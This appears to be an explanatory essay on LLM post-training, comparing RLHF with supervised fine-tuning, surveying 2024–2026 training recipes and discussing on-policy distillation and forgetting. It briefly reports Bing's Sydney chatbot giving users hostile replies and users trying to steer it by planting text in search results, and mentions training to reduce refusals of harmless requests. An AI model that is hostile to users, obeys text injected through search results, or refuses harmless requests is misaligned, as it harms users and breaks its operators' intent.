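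Habryka and Christiano then disagreed about control. Habryka argued that good supervised data would have been much more painful to produce, and that supervised fine-tuning would have made it much harder to control the model in fine-grained ways, such as keeping it from saying controversial things. Habryka saw this as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that supervised data seemed "way more fine-grained in what you are getting the AI to do", and that supervised fine-tuning was simply worse. He blamed the failures of earlier chatbots mainly on much weaker underlying models.

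Christiano and Habryka meant different things by "fine-grained". Christiano was right about the detail in each label, but Habryka was thinking of suppressing a particular kind of answer across all the prompts that might provoke it. To do that with demonstrations, a developer has to think of those prompts and write a good reply to each, and may still miss some that users find. With comparisons, the developer can target the controversial answers the model actually gives.

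Christiano did see some advantage in RLHF as a means of control. Elsewhere in the thread he preferred it to hackier alternatives because it is more flexible and developers can change its reward function. The disagreement about control was therefore narrower than it first looked. They still disagreed about how much worse a product trained only on demonstrations would have been, and neither had a measurement of this.

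### Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the cost of rare failures

A few weeks later Habryka saw a better test in the chatbot that Microsoft had put into its search engine Bing. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, sometimes gave users hostile replies. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if Gwern was right, using OpenAI's RLHF pipeline instead of supervised training on chat transcripts made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

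The example is weak because it rests on a guess. Even if the guess is right, Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways that matter. Bing read web pages as it answered, which ChatGPT did not do at the time, and users were trying to steer Bing by getting text into its search results.

Another commenter thought Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself a lot. Text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, and neither had been through RLHF. Habryka accepted that poor data could be the explanation but was sceptical, and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

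The most useful idea in the thread was a commenter's guess, which the commenter called "pretty uninformed," that the two methods differ only modestly in producing good responses but more in avoiding bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones. If so, both Christiano and Habryka could be right, Christiano about head-to-head comparisons and Habryka about products.

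For example, suppose a supervised model gives an unacceptable answer once in 100 conversations and an RLHF model once in 1,000, and that they are otherwise equally good. If an unacceptable answer always loses to an acceptable one, the RLHF model wins 50.45 per cent of comparisons. A developer would need roughly 50,000 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. In a million conversations, however, the supervised model would give 10,000 unacceptable answers and the RLHF model 1,000.

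How much this matters depends on the use. One participant pointed out that someone who generates five answers and keeps the best cares little about the worst. A company with a public chatbot shows users every answer, including the worst, unless it builds a filter.

There is little direct evidence for this guess, and InstructGPT is a partial counterexample. It made things up more often than the supervised model did on tasks that supplied the facts. To test the guess properly, a developer would need to train both kinds of model from the same base and count rare failures on prompts designed to provoke them, because an ordinary win rate would not reveal them.

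### Training recipes from 2024 to 2026

Published recipes are a different kind of evidence, because a developer who pays for a training stage presumably thinks it is worth having. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the stages that many developers used up to June 2026.

| Model and developer | Date | Training after the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | July 2024 | Six rounds, each with a reward model, selection of the best samples, SFT and DPO |
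| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | November 2024 | SFT, DPO, then RL with checkable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | RL only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Cold-start SFT, RL on reasoning, SFT on selected samples, final RL |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | December 2025 | SFT, DPO and RL with checkable rewards, in separate versions for reasoning and for instructions |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Six specialists trained by RL, SFT on their output, one mixed RL run |
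| MiMo Flash v2 (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | SFT, about six specialist teachers, on-policy distillation |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | SFT on text, then RL on text and images together |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | SFT, then RL on reasoning, on agent tasks and on general behaviour, with distillation across stages |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | Ten or more specialists, on-policy distillation |
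| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | SFT, then two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | Three specialists trained by RL, SFT on their output, final RL |

Supervised fine-tuning still comes first in most of these recipes, but in several it also comes later. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT a second time on samples selected from its own reinforcement learning, and MAI-Thinking-1 used SFT to combine what three specialist models had learned into one model. The demonstrations in these later stages came from reinforcement learning, whereas in the standard pipeline people wrote the demonstrations and reinforcement learning then improved on them.

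The reward has changed too. In RL with checkable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. The program can judge any number of answers to the same problem. If a model makes eight attempts at each of 17,000 problems, the program judges 136,000 answers for almost nothing. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* puts the cost of a human comparison at 67 cents. At that price, the same number of human judgements would cost about $91,000, and the developer would have to pay again for the next pass through the problems.

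Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 keep preference training (DPO) between SFT and training on checkable rewards. This fits with using comparisons to train qualities such as tone and helpfulness, and programs to check correctness. The comparisons in DPO don't have to come from people, however. Sharma and colleagues observed that developers of open models had often replaced human annotators with AI models in both SFT and preference training.

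DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the most informative model here on whether demonstrations have to come first. DeepSeek trained it without them, applying group relative policy optimisation directly to a base model, and it learned to reason at length. A capable base model can therefore start reinforcement learning without demonstrations when a program can mark its answers and some of its early attempts succeed. DeepSeek still began training R1 with a cold-start SFT stage. Lambert and Timbers describe R1-Zero as a way to seed reasoning behaviour for the full training run rather than as a separate product.

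The rest of the table is weaker evidence because it gives the order of the stages but not how much data each used or what happened when one was left out. A team may keep a stage because it is cheap and they already know how to run it. Lambert and Timbers give partly organisational reasons for using specialists in 2026. Separate groups can train them in parallel, and each group follows a well-understood routine of SFT and then RL. The technical reason is that mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually compete when they are trained in a single run.

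### Distillation from several teachers

The newest stage in these recipes, on-policy distillation, is neither SFT nor RLHF. A student model writes its own response, and a teacher model then supplies a probability for every possible token at each position. With $h_t$ for the prompt and everything the student has written so far, training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\right].$$

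The student learns from its own output, as in PPO, but it gets guidance on every token instead of one score for the whole response. When there are several teachers, each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject, such as mathematics or coding. Once the teachers exist, the method needs no human labels.

It also shares the weakness of mode-seeking training. If the teacher scores two search queries equally, the student can drop one of them with little penalty.

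Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *ACLArena*, when plain on-policy distillation collapsed while training agents to search for information. They attributed the collapse to the student model's tendency to concentrate on one option where the teacher model gave weight to several. They added a term that, like SFT, penalises the student for leaving out the teacher's other options, and applied it where the teacher's predictions were uncertain.

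### An agent that skipped supervised fine-tuning

The same study helps clarify when a model needs demonstrations. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter base model, on four tasks. For mathematics and instruction following, they went straight to reinforcement learning because they judged that the base model could already reason to some extent. For search and online retail, they began with SFT on selected successful attempts. In the retail task, the agent deals with a simulated customer and can use up to fifteen tools.

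The next table shows a separate specialist for each task, scored out of 100.

| Task | Training | Base model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | RL only | 6.5 | 25.8 |
| Following explicit instructions | RL only | 46.0 | 86.2 |
| Answering questions by searching | SFT, then RL | 13.3 | 49.9 |
| Online retail | SFT, then RL | 3.5 | 33.2 |

To use a tool, the agent must write the tool's name and the details of its request in a fixed format between special markers. If it gets the format wrong, the program can't carry out the request. When the researchers tried reinforcement learning on search without SFT, the share of responses in a valid format fell during training, and more responses hit the length limit before they finished.

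The base model needed SFT as a cold start because it lacked a convention that it was unlikely to discover by chance. A few demonstrations can teach such a convention directly. A low initial score was not the reason, since the model scored higher on search than on mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues saw something similar when comparisons alone failed to teach the layout of a mathematics answer.

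The table gives no scores from between the two stages, so it can't show how much of the gain on search and retail came from SFT. The researchers conclude that SFT establishes valid behaviour and that reinforcement learning supplies the main gains in ability. The format result supports the claim about SFT well, but the claim about reinforcement learning rests more on comparisons between whole training pipelines, which differ in several ways.

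### What a supervised stage can undo

SFT was also more disruptive than reinforcement learning (RL), typically changing the model's weights three to seven times as much. When Wang and colleagues trained one model on the four tasks in turn, the retail stage cut its search score from 45.2 to 14.6 and its mathematics score from 23.3 to 6.0. That stage included both SFT and RL, so the drops can't be attributed to SFT alone.

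Reinforcement learning did not always preserve old abilities either. The instruction-following specialist had no SFT, and its mathematics score fell from 6.5 to zero. The finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting may therefore not hold for every task.

The researchers then tried to restore what the model had lost. One attempt used on-policy distillation from the model's earlier versions, and another used SFT on selected answers from the four specialists.

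| Model | Mathematics | Search | Retail | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After all four tasks in turn | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| With on-policy distillation added | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| With SFT on specialists' answers added | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| SFT on specialists' answers, then separate RL for each task | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Both methods recovered most of the lost mathematics and search performance, but SFT badly damaged instruction following. Poor demonstrations probably weren't the cause, because the specialist that produced them scored 86.2 on the same instruction-following test. The two methods used different teachers, so the comparison of on-policy and off-policy imitation isn't perfectly controlled.

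In the last row, reinforcement learning after SFT brought instruction following back to 85.0. That model has an advantage over the others because it switches between small sets of added weights, one for each task. Its success still helps explain why Microsoft followed SFT on specialists' answers with a final round of RL, and why DeepSeek had done the same with V3.2.

These results come from one base model and one order of tasks, and a larger model might forget less.

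### Where human comparisons remain

The training in *ACLArena* may have involved almost no people. A model produced the demonstrations, automatic rewards scored the answers, and the retail customers were simulated. Work of this kind no longer needs the thousands of hours of human comparison that OpenAI paid for in 2020, because a program can check the outcome of each task.

A program can't check most of what people want from an assistant, such as whether a refusal was excessive or a tone was right, so the reward has to come from people or from a model that stands in for them. The last RL stage for GLM-5 covers general behaviour. According to Wang and colleagues, the last one for MAI-Thinking-1 concentrates on improving safety and style and on reducing refusals of harmless requests. Its developer keeps some science and coding problems in that stage so that the model does not lose its reasoning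 ability.

The stage lists do not show whether people or an AI judge made the comparisons. An AI judge may have learned from human comparisons, in which case people's choices and any biases in them still shape the result indirectly. Christiano anticipated something like this in 2023, when he suggested that developers might eventually use a model's own predictions of human judgements instead of collecting new ones for each task.
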